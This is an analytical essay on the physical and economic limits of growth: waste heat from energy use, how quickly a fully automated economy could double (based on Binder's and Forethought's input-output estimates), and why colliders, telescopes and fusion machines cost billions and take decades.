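The model probably understates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would add about 2.4 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air already trap about 2.7 watts per square metre and have warmed the planet by more than 1°C. Waste heat today is 0.04 watts per square metre, so greenhouse gases are by far the bigger problem for now.

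### Why solar power adds less heat

Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up. A solar panel uses sunlight that has already arrived, and the ground would have turned most of it into heat anyway. The panel warms the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected:

extra heat per joule of electricity = (ground's reflectivity − panel's reflectivity) / panel's efficiency

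Balbi and Lingam give a best case for solar power of about 0.3 joules of added heat per joule of electricity, for a perfect panel that turns all the light into electricity on a planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight. Real panels add more heat. A panel that reflects 10 percent of the light and turns 20 percent into electricity adds 1.25 joules over pale desert that reflected 35 percent, or 0.5 joules over darker ground that reflected 20 percent. A nuclear station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 joules, because both its waste heat and the electricity end up warming the planet.

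Solar power therefore allows one to three more doublings than nuclear power before reaching the same warming, but land area also limits it. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, just over eight doublings from today's energy use.

### How soon growth would reach the limit

*Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) extends energy use from the present 18 terawatts at its historical growth rate of about 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, energy use would grow tenfold each century, and waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy used this calculation to show that growth in energy use has to stop fairly soon compared with how long civilisation might last, and did not intend it as a prediction.

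Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows by 1 percent a year, a planet like the Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Cutting waste heat to a tenth through better efficiency delays this by 230 years at 1 percent growth, but by only three years and four months if energy use doubles every year.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) argue in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI could bring the limit much closer. They say AI's electricity use has been growing by 15 percent a year, and if all energy use grew that fast, the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. Fuel would not run out first, because the heavy hydrogen in seawater could power fusion for almost 150 years at 15 percent growth, and for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use.

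The 67-year figure is misleading as a forecast about AI because it applies AI's growth rate to the whole world's energy use from the start. Data centres, which Nachtrieb and Smith seem to count entirely as AI, use only about 50 gigawatts. Starting from there, 15 percent growth would take about 107 years to reach the same level. Nachtrieb and Smith also acknowledge that expensive electricity and more efficient chips could slow the growth long before then. Still, their calculation shows that even a huge reserve doesn't last long when growth is rapid.

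### Growth without more energy

*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) lists three ways to keep growing beyond the heat limit: moving activity into space, reflecting some sunlight away, and producing more value from the same energy. Reflecting 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs would offset the heat from about 1,200 terawatts, but energy use would soon exceed that amount if it kept doubling. Computing might be among the easiest industries to move into orbit, because its product is information, which doesn't have to be shipped back. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, which adds damage from waste heat to an economic growth model, finds that growth can last only if people do something about the heat.

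Economists usually stress producing more value from the same energy. Murphy's data show that the energy used per dollar of world output has been falling by about 1.1 percent a year. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, calculate that productivity has historically improved fast enough to support economic and population growth totalling 1.2 percent a year, which would double the economy in 58 years. Doubling output every year without using more energy would require halving the energy per dollar every year, and at the historical pace a single halving takes more than six decades.

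Many machines have little room to become more efficient. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and Murphy notes that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Further growth would have to come mostly from activities that need little energy, such as counselling or art.

Murphy doubts that this could continue. If half the economy depends on physical resources whose supply has stopped growing, and total output still grows tenfold each century, physical goods would fall to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to income. Murphy argues that one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

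That last step is weak because the price of energy depends on what people would do with a little more of it, which in a rich economy might be heating a swimming pool rather than cooking dinner. Necessities can therefore take a small share of spending without becoming easy to monopolise. Farmland now takes only a small share of national income, although everyone still has to eat. But its share fell because yields rose faster than demand. If the energy supply is capped, rich people might keep bidding up the price of energy to run more machines. Energy's share of spending would then rise and hold back growth, so Murphy would be right in effect.

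Computing is the best candidate for economic growth without more energy. Closing the 1.4-million-fold gap to the Landauer limit would allow the same electricity to support about 20 doublings in the amount of thinking. If people valued more software, science and entertainment as highly as more physical goods, the economy could keep growing long after its energy use had levelled off. But if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and physical goods is below 1, the extra thinking will make up a shrinking share of spending and add less and less to output.

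## How fast factories could build more factories

Even a solar grid that generates as much energy in ten days as it took to build needs factories to make its panels and cables. Those factories need steel, machine tools and buildings, which other factories must supply. Under full automation, no step in this loop needs people, so an economy can grow as fast as its equipment can produce more equipment. Economists can estimate this self-reproduction rate using Wassily Leontief's input-output tables and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest growth those tables allow, both developed in the 1930s and 1940s.

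### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and government statisticians take so long to compile the results that the latest detailed tables describe 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and machines that each industry owns. Binder recounts that Leontief used input-output tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

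Suppose that an economy has two industries, one making steel and the other making machines, and that the machines can work in either.

| | To make 1 tonne of steel a year | To make 1 machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0 | 10 tonnes |
| Machines needed in place | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Making one new machine a year occupies half a machine in the machine factory. The ten tonnes of steel it contains occupy another half (10 × 0.05) at the steelworks. Each new machine therefore takes one machine-year of work in total. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, then

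self-reproduction rate = 1 / (10 × 0.05 + 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.9 a year

and the number of machines doubles every nine months. To grow this fast, the economy has to keep half its machines in each industry. With 80 percent of them in steelworks, it would pile up steel that the factories could not use and would at first grow at only 0.3 a year.

Real tables have hundreds of industries, so the calculation needs matrices. Let x be the list of all outputs. A contains the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, B the equipment it needs in place, and D the equipment it wears out. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything,

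x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is everything the economy makes. The terms on the right are what it uses up, what replaces worn-out equipment, and what adds new equipment. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every output above zero, and the value of g for that mix is the self-reproduction rate.

### Binder's estimate with today's methods

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves this equation for 398 US industries, counting the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms rely on. If labour cost nothing and plants kept their current hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in about 14 months. Coarser data for other rich countries give similar rates, including 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. These rates are probably a little low, because the same coarse data give 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61.

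He then adds the main costs and delays one at a time. In the table, "round the clock" means wartime hours, with stops only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate, present hours | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| The above, plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
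| The above, plus twice the capital for mining | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| The above, plus construction lags | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| The above, plus consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Robots make little difference because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that works day and night and replaces labour worth $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and on Binder's central estimate it could do the cognitive work of about 130 workers. At the same wage, it would earn back its cost in about three weeks, although Binder's own figure is one week.

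These costs matter more than Binder later suggested. He wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase in them would not significantly affect growth, but in his own calculation it lowers the growth rate at present hours from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The true cost of computing could be more than ten times his central figure, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary so widely.

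The mining row also looks optimistic. Most of the fall in the growth rate comes from oil and gas, and poorer metal ores alone would lower it by only about 0.02. Binder also uses the doubled mining cost to represent the cost of replacing fossil fuels. But when *The AI Industrial Explosion* models that replacement directly, at the prices expected for 2030, the round-the-clock rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar, before accounting for construction lags. The solar version has only four hours of battery storage, which would not last the night. An economy that used today's designs without fossil fuels would therefore need at least a year and a half to double, unless it found something better than the panels and batteries now on sale.

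### The cost of waiting

In the two-industry example, a new machine starts work the moment somebody finishes making it. Real machines need shipping and installing, and buildings take much longer. Let k be the growth rate without any delay and τ the lag between making equipment and using it. The equipment starting work today is what the economy made τ years ago, when its stock K was smaller:

dK/dt = k × K(t − τ)

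If K grows steadily as e^(λt), the stock τ years ago was e^(−λτ) times its present size, so

λ = k·e^(−λτ)

The growth rate λ appears on both sides of the equation, but you can find it quickly by trial and error. With k = 1 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.70 works because e^(−0.35) is also 0.70.

| Lag (years) | Growth rate if k = 1 | Growth rate if k = 2 | Growth rate if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
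| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

At k = 1, a two-year lag lengthens the doubling time from about eight months to about 20. The lag slows growth much more in an economy that could otherwise grow faster. With a two-year lag, machines ten times as productive raise the growth rate only 2.6-fold. Engineers in such an economy would do better to speed up construction than to improve the machines further. Halving the lag to one year would raise growth by 58 percent, while doubling the machines' productivity again would raise it by 22 percent.

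The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. If they commit them evenly over two years, the average beam or pump waits one year before it is useful. A two-year lag therefore corresponds to a four-year project, such as a large power station. Binder assumes an average lag of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a one-year build, and one month for equipment.

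### Record and typical build times

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, whereas most factories take one to two years, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Construction times for nuclear reactors vary even more. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan took a little over three years in the 1990s, while Vogtle 3 in Georgia, US, a reactor of similar size, took about ten.

Some of this time is physically necessary. Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water, and engineers usually test its strength after 28 days, although heat and additives can speed up the hardening. The brick lining of a new furnace has to dry and warm up slowly, because trapped water would turn to steam and crack it. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps that have to happen in order. A new chip plant also produces many faulty chips at first, and its engineers need time to find the causes.

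| Product | Typical production time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 3 days | Melting, casting and rolling |
| Aluminium | 1 week | Refining and electrolysis |
| Precast concrete | 2 weeks | Curing |
| Advanced chips | 90 days | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
| Large transformer | 3 months | Winding, drying and assembly |
| Ship's hull | 12 months | Assembly |

Such steps delay output without limiting its quantity, since a plant can have thousands of wafers in progress at once. If every product in the economy took 90 days to make, the lag formula would give a growth rate of 0.82 at k = 1, so the economy would still double in ten months. The same delay would matter much more if the economy could otherwise double in weeks. Even at k = 10, it could double at most once every 66 days.

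If the physical work of building a factory takes only 168 days, as the Shanghai record suggests, then more than half of a one-year build and about three-quarters of a two-year build is unnecessary. This is only a rough guide, because a car factory is simpler than a chip plant. Most of the wait for large transformers is time spent in a queue, and most of the wait for power lines is due to planning and legal disputes.

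Bad management keeps half-finished buildings idle while crews wait for parts or correct mistakes. Cheap cognitive labour should reduce bad management even if people do all the building. A queue for transformers would slow the early years of a boom, but it would disappear once transformer makers had expanded to match the rest of the economy.

Long waits for permits are less of a problem for growth than they seem, provided that officials grant the permits by the time firms are ready to build. Waiting ties up little steel or machinery, so a firm could apply years ahead. But if permits took ten years and the economy doubled annually, firms would have to apply now for about a thousand times as many factories as they need today. Officials would have to believe the forecasts and approve applications on that scale.

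### How much people consume

An automated economy would consume some of its output instead of reinvesting it all. Economists often estimate how much an economy would choose to invest with a formula that Frank Ramsey's work inspired:

growth rate = (self-reproduction rate − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. The consumption row in Binder's table is consistent with an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10 percent a year. That discount rate is high, but it includes some allowance for the risk that a war or other catastrophe destroys the investment.

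With a self-reproduction rate of 0.59, growth varies widely across plausible values of η and the discount rate. An η of 1 and a discount rate of 2 percent would allow growth of 0.57 a year, while an η of 2 and a discount rate of 10 percent would allow about 0.25. The doubling time therefore ranges from 1.2 to 2.8 years, so people's patience may affect growth as much as most of the engineering does.

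Binder expects competition to push investment up. If two countries start at the same size and can grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would therefore have a reason to reinvest more.

### Starting from today's economy

The rates so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has far too few machine makers. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1 to 17 percent of output, metal production from 0.6 to 7 percent, and construction from 5 to 20 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent.

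To see how this slows the start, suppose that the two-industry economy also makes shoes. Of its 100 machines, 85 make shoes and the other 15 produce steel and more machines. Those 15 make 15 machines a year, but 10 of these replace worn-out ones, so the total at first grows by only 5 percent a year. If all the extra machines go into steel and machine-making, the economy takes 3.3 years to reach 200 machines. The next doubling takes 1.2 years and the one after that 0.9.

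Binder finds a similar pattern in a model of 71 US industries that keeps people's consumption from falling. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country now makes little of either relative to what it would need. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Its first doubling could take almost seven years if investors waited longer or saved less.

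Tearing down offices and shops to reuse their parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of that is housing, which people need and which would make poor factories.

The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. Suppose that a fully automated sector grows at a rate λ and also receives a fraction f of the old economy's output each year. It becomes as large as the old economy after

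t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λv/f)

where v is the value of capital relative to a year's output, about 2.5 in the United States. With λ at 0.6, investing 13 percent of output, about what the country now spends on buildings and equipment, gives 4.2 years. Investing a mere 0.1 percent gives 12.2 years. A 130-fold difference in investment therefore changes the date less than threefold, because the automated sector soon provides most of its own growth.

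Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the first years, as investors bid against everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might employ more people than they do now, until there were enough robots to replace them.

### Redesigned and older production methods

Firms chose their present methods to save expensive labour, and they borrow at low interest rates to buy equipment that lasts for decades. Both choices would be mistakes in an economy with cheap robots and rapid growth. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billion-fold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so the machine would be a negligible part of the total for almost all of its useful life. Firms would do better to build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner.

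Binder estimated the effect of several such changes, assuming round-the-clock work and the fastest demonstrated build times. With no human workers, mines and factories would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and removing them would raise the self-reproduction rate to 0.88. Bringing average plants closer to the best ones, building less durable equipment and using more robot labour per machine would raise it further, to between 1.28 and 1.41. The economy would then double in about six months.

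Using older factory designs could also speed up growth. The self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but had less capital per tonne of steel. If workers cost almost nothing, the old mill is the better design. Binder let his model choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that have changed little enough to compare. Together with most of the other changes, this gives a rate of 1.7 to 1.8 and a doubling time of less than five months.

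The case for removing offices is strong, but the later steps are much less certain. Binder's figures for how far engineers could simplify each kind of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. He also did not recalculate how quickly the older methods would use up resources, which could matter because steelmakers in the 1960s used more than twice as much energy per tonne as they do now. His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The slower end of that range seems easier to defend.

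### Davidson and Hadshar's stages

In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots run factories that build more robots and factories. The third is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see assemble products from tiny pieces.

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates for the start of the second stage. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so their plants take about two years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. Their second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the robot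 factory, because the factory's owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, buyers would have to pay for the new factories almost at once. After adjusting for this and for cheaper design and supervision, they again arrive at about a year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the first method and put less weight on the second method. At one point in their note, they also describe the initial doubling time as a few years rather than one year.

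The two analyses differ more over what happens next. Binder holds technology fixed, while Forethought expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved for about every three doublings of production. If robots follow that pattern, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

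for an infinite number of doublings, so something else would have to slow them down. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a speed limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Animals show that complicated things can reproduce this quickly, but unlike factories, they don't have to smelt aluminium or make computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar also calculate that costs could fall far enough before the Earth runs out of room for robots. They allow for 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, or 10,000 terawatts, which is more than the 6,000 terawatts Binder expects from covering all the world's land with solar panels. The difference is less than one doubling, so it hardly affects the conclusion. A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that robots could become cheap while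 some other essential equipment did not.

### When people still do the physical work

In the thinking-only case, growth stops when nobody is free to operate another machine. Suppose each machine in the two-industry economy needs two people and 100 machines already employ everyone. Another machine would add nothing. Forethought estimates that AI advice, better management and former office workers could together allow the same population to run ten times as many machines. If so, the economy could grow at its full rate of 0.9 a year for just over two and a half years.

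For those first years, an observer might struggle to tell the two cases apart. The real gain would probably be smaller and slower. Davidson and Hadshar base part of their estimate on differences between workers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and US labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour. Some of that gap comes from strength, practice and local wages, which an AI can't supply through a phone.

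The workers would have to install the extra machines as well as operate them. In Binder's automated economy, construction makes up about a fifth of output. A human workforce growing that quickly would need to move a large share of its people onto building sites, where most would be beginners. Cheap cognitive labour might help most by speeding up the design of robots, after which the thinking-only case would no longer apply.

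### Buyers, recipes and GDP

If machine tool production doubled every year, other machine makers would buy the tools at first, but investors would pay for this growth only if they expected demand for the final products. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That could sustain demand for the first three or four doublings if poor people had the money, which depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax them. Further growth would need new uses for physical goods, and an arms race is one of the more likely ones.

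The input-output method also assumes that doubling every input doubles the output. Leontief's successful steel forecast covered five years in an economy that kept roughly the same shape, whereas machinery's share of output becomes 16 times as large in Binder's economy. Mass production might lower costs, and Binder's results suggest that changing the recipes would on balance speed up growth. But an input-output table can also hide a bottleneck inside a broad industry. Data centres would be only about 0.5 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, which makes chips look unimportant. But the most advanced chips need lithography machines that only one company makes, with parts from specialised suppliers, and the share of spending does not show how quickly those suppliers could expand. Older kinds of chips would be easier to produce in large numbers, and could be used instead if AI ran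 on them efficiently enough.

The tables have no row for land either, because no industry produces it. This hardly affects the first few doublings, but the growth rate the tables imply cannot continue once suitable sites run out.

Another objection is that physical output is different from GDP. Binder agrees and doesn't convert one into the other, since goods would become so cheap that today's prices would be meaningless. The economist Phil Trammell makes a related point in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, saying that "real GDP is not a quantity". GDP growth is an average weighted by spending, so cost disease can pull it down. Suppose that physical goods double every year and human services grow by 2 percent. If goods take half of spending, GDP grows at a rate of about 0.36 a year. If goods become so cheap that they take only a tenth, the rate is 0.09, even though the factories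 are expanding just as fast.

Someone could therefore expect an industrial explosion and still forecast single-digit GDP growth, but this is plausible only if people spend most of their income on things that machines don't make. New machines count towards GDP as investment. If an economy spent half its income on them, physical goods would keep a large weight in GDP, and GDP would have to grow quickly too.

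### Human tasks and political refusal

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some essential tasks for decades, and on their slow path an explosion might not show up in the data until after 2100, as Coey summarises it. Binder answers that only some tasks matter for his calculation, because factories can make more factories if machines do the mining, construction, machining and assembly, even if people still do all the babysitting and singing. This is convincing for services that people buy for themselves, but less so for tasks that the factories depend on, such as repairing a rare kind of equipment. Binder replies that workers freed by automation could do these tasks at first, and that engineers would probably automate them before those workers ran out.

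He gives a similar answer about slow adoption, arguing that a few extra years make little difference to the date when nobody knows whether AI capable of all this will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But the delay could be longer than that. In the formula above, the first doubling comes eight years later if investors put in 0.1 percent of output instead of 13 percent. That is long enough for a country to retrain workers or pass laws, or to fall far behind a rival.

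Governments could also refuse permission to build. Binder thinks the economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, according to the outline of his interview with Moorhouse. The lag formula partly supports him if rules only cause delay. With k = 1 and an average lag of four years, the economy would still double every 2.3 years. But a cap on the number of factories would limit growth however quickly builders worked.

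Binder argues that such a cap would not last. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, and if the United States banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. An agreement between the two countries would also have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

The San Francisco area has kept its strict limits on housing construction despite the profits available, which suggests that this kind of competition can be weak. But a city that blocks housing doesn't risk invasion by one that allows it. Military rivalry would make restraint harder for large countries, but a small country that wanted to defect would still need ore, energy, and chips from suppliers that the large countries might control.

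## Why large scientific instruments cost billions and take decades

A firm can open one factory and add others later, but a particle collider can't be used until its ring is complete, because the beams have to travel all the way round. The energy the beams must reach largely determines the ring's size. Telescopes and fusion experiments also have to be large for physical reasons. Cheap cognitive labour could improve the design and management of these instruments, but how much money and time it would save depends on how much of each is spent on thinking rather than building.

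### Why colliders are so large

A proton collider sends two beams round a ring in opposite directions and makes them collide. Magnets bend the beams to keep them in the ring. For a proton or an electron,

momentum = 0.3 × B × ρ

where momentum is in GeV/c, B is the magnetic field in tesla and ρ is the radius of the bend in metres. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, a unit of energy, and dividing it by the speed of light, c, gives a momentum. Near the speed of light, a particle's energy in GeV and its momentum in GeV/c are almost the same number.

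The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was designed for 7,000 GeV per beam and uses magnets of 8.33 tesla. The formula gives a bending radius of 2.8 km, or a circumference of 17.6 km. The actual ring is 26.7 km long because it also needs straight sections, for example where the beams collide.

CERN hopes to follow it with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), two machines that would use the same 90.7 km tunnel in turn. FCC-ee would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. FCC-hh would later collide protons at a total energy of 84.6 TeV (84,600 GeV), using 14-tesla magnets (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025, *Comparative evaluation of future collider options*). Each proton would carry half that energy, 42,300 GeV, and magnets of that strength would bend its path with a radius of 10.1 km. The bends would add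 up to 63 km, about 70 percent of the ring.

Engineers can't get round this formula, but they can choose between a longer tunnel and stronger magnets. The pressure on a magnet's coils rises with the square of the field, from about 270 times atmospheric pressure at 8.33 tesla to 770 times at 14 tesla. The stronger magnets also need niobium-tin, a brittle superconductor, instead of the LHC's niobium-titanium. Magnets made with newer superconductors could exceed 20 tesla, which would raise FCC-hh's collision energy to about 120 TeV. But test bending magnets made with these materials have reached only 2 to 4 tesla, and Arduini and colleagues allow 25 years to develop a full-length one. Even with 20-tesla magnets, a collider in the existing LHC tunnel would reach only 34 TeV.

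Electrons are much easier to bend at the energies FCC-ee needs, but they lose energy as light whenever they turn. The loss on each lap is

energy lost (GeV) = 0.0000885 × E⁴ / ρ

where E is the electron's energy in GeV. At the same energy and radius, a proton loses about ten trillion times less, because it is 1,836 times as heavy and the loss falls with the fourth power of mass.

FCC-ee needs electrons at 120 GeV to produce Higgs bosons. At that energy, an electron would lose 1.8 GeV per lap in a ring with a bending radius of 10.1 km and 6.6 GeV in one with the LHC's radius. CERN limits the radiated power to 50 megawatts per beam, so the smaller ring could hold about a quarter as many electrons per metre of beam. This is one reason Arduini and colleagues expect an electron collider in the LHC tunnel to produce about a tenth as many useful collisions a year as FCC-ee.

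A larger ring costs more to dig but less to power. If a ring of radius ρ and energy E costs aρ + bE⁴/ρ, where a and b are constants, the cheapest radius is E²√(b/a), so doubling the energy makes the cheapest ring four times as large. A straight accelerator's length only has to grow in proportion to energy. But each bunch of particles passes through it only once, and rings produce more collisions per unit of electricity up to a total energy of 300 to 350 GeV.

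### Why telescopes and fusion experiments are large

Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening or reflects off a mirror. The smallest angle a telescope can distinguish is therefore

θ = 1.22 × λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the diameter of the main mirror and θ is in radians. At a wavelength of two thousandths of a millimetre, the 6.5-metre James Webb Space Telescope can separate points 0.077 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The 39-metre Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), which the European Southern Observatory (ESO) is building in Chile, should manage 0.013. On the ground, moving air blurs the image far more than this, but a computer can correct much of the blur by bending a flexible mirror hundreds of times a second.

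The light a mirror collects also grows with the square of its diameter, but telescope costs used to rise even faster. *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (2026) cites an exponent of 2.5 for single-mirror telescopes built between 1980 and 2004, so doubling the diameter multiplied the cost by 5.7. Scaling up at that rate from the 8.1-metre Gemini telescope, which cost about $200 million, gives $10.6 billion for the ELT. The same comparison lists the ELT's cost as 1,648 million, apparently also in dollars.

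Most of the difference comes from building the mirror out of 798 small segments, which factories can produce in series. *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024) reports that clever design also made the Hobby-Eberly Telescope in Texas and a similar one in South Africa five to six times cheaper than others of their size. Their mirrors stay at a fixed tilt, which simplifies the structure but limits them to part of the sky.

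Space telescopes need no dome and do not sag under their own weight. *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025), a history by the telescope's designers, suggests that their costs rise with mirror diameter D to the power of only 1.6 to 1.8. It argues that new technology lowers the cost at every size but does not change the exponent.

In a fusion experiment, light nuclei have to stay hot and close together long enough to fuse. The most common design, the tokamak, holds this hot gas, or plasma, inside a ring-shaped magnetic field. Turbulence carries the heat outwards in small, irregular steps, so the time it takes to escape is roughly

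confinement time = a² / χ

where a is the distance from the centre of the plasma to its edge and χ measures how quickly turbulence spreads the heat. Measurements on many tokamaks also show confinement time rising with about the square of the machine's size when other conditions are equal. ITER, which seven partners including the European Union are building in southern France, has a plasma ring with a radius of 6.2 metres. That is about twice the radius of JET, Europe's previous large tokamak, so the heat should stay in roughly four times as long.

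Better materials can make fusion machines smaller. If the plasma's pressure rises in proportion to the pressure of the magnetic field, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. A tokamak with magnets twice as strong could then produce 16 times as much power from the same volume. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems used this principle to design SPARC, a tokamak much smaller than ITER. Cheap cognitive labour might do more for fusion by finding a better superconductor than by managing the construction of a machine like ITER.

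### A formula for the cost of accelerators

Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, fitted a simple formula to 17 accelerators that laboratories had built or carefully costed:

cost = 2 × (L/10 km)^½ + β × (E/1 TeV)^½ + 2 × (P/100 MW)^½

The cost is in billions of 2014 dollars, L is the total tunnel length, E is the energy and P is the site's electric power. The coefficient β is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting magnets and 10 for superconducting cavities, which accelerate particles with radio waves. The result is accurate to within about 30 percent.

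The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas would have had 87 km of tunnel, an energy of 40 TeV and a power supply of about 100 megawatts. The formula gives

2 × √8.7 + 2 × √40 + 2 × √1 = 5.9 + 12.6 + 2.0 = $20.5 billion

compared with Shiltsev's range of $19 to $25 billion from the project's own estimates. This is a weak test, because that collider was one of the 17 he used to fit the formula.

The formula underestimates the cost of FCC-ee. With the combination of cavities and ordinary magnets that Shiltsev assumed for a similar machine, it gives $10.7 billion, or about $14 billion in 2024 prices. CERN's current estimate, including its own staff, is equivalent to about $21 billion, which is outside the 30 percent margin. The formula is roughly right about the tunnel, at $8 billion compared with CERN's $7 billion, but gives less than a third of CERN's figure for the accelerator itself. One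 likely reason is that FCC-ee needs three sets of magnets, one for each of its two beams and one for a booster that keeps topping up the beams.

Different accounting methods make such comparisons harder. European laboratories usually quote the price of contracts, while American ones add the costs of staff and research and an allowance for unexpected costs. Shiltsev reports that the American total can be 2 to 2.5 times as high for the same machine. *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force* (2022) compared similar formulas with a 30-parameter model and still gave each proposed collider a range of costs.

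Because the cost of a collider's magnets or cavities scales with the square root of its energy, doubling the energy adds only 41 percent to that cost. Shiltsev attributes this partly to the large fixed cost of management, research and design. Cheap cognitive labour would reduce that fixed cost more than other costs, so it might help small accelerators more than large ones.

### Costs and dates for four projects

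| Project | Early estimate | Latest estimate or final cost | Early start date | Latest or actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC-ee | CHF 10.5 billion (2019, without detectors) | CHF 15.3 billion (13.7 without detectors) | By 2040 | 2048 |
| ITER | About €5 billion (2006) | €25.8 billion for Europe's share alone | 2016 | 2034 |
| ELT | €1.08 billion (2012) | About $1.65 billion | Early 2020s | 2029 |
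| James Webb | $5.0 billion (2009) | $9.7 billion | 2014 | Launched in December 2021 |

These figures use different price levels and cover different things, so they are a rough guide to how much estimates change. NASA's first ideas for the Webb telescope included a 2007 launch and a cost far below its 2009 estimate.

No government has yet committed to FCC-ee. CERN (2026) announced on 22 May that its Council, which represents the member states, had made the machine its preferred next project. The Council asked CERN's managers to develop a funding plan and expects to decide by 2028. Heise's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) calls financing the greatest challenge. CERN (2025) reported that private donors had pledged €860 million, which is about 5 percent of the cost. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls the mood among American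 physicists after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, when workers had already dug more than 20 km of its tunnel.

The estimated cost of Europe's share of ITER rose by €4.2 billion in 2025, according to a European Court of Auditors warning reported in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Europe pays a little under half of the construction costs, so the new figure is about ten times what the 2006 estimate implied for Europe, although it includes inflation and probably some running costs.

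Assembly is now going better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early. The last should be in place by about mid-2027. The same outlet's *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that in October Europe finished making its final section of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma.

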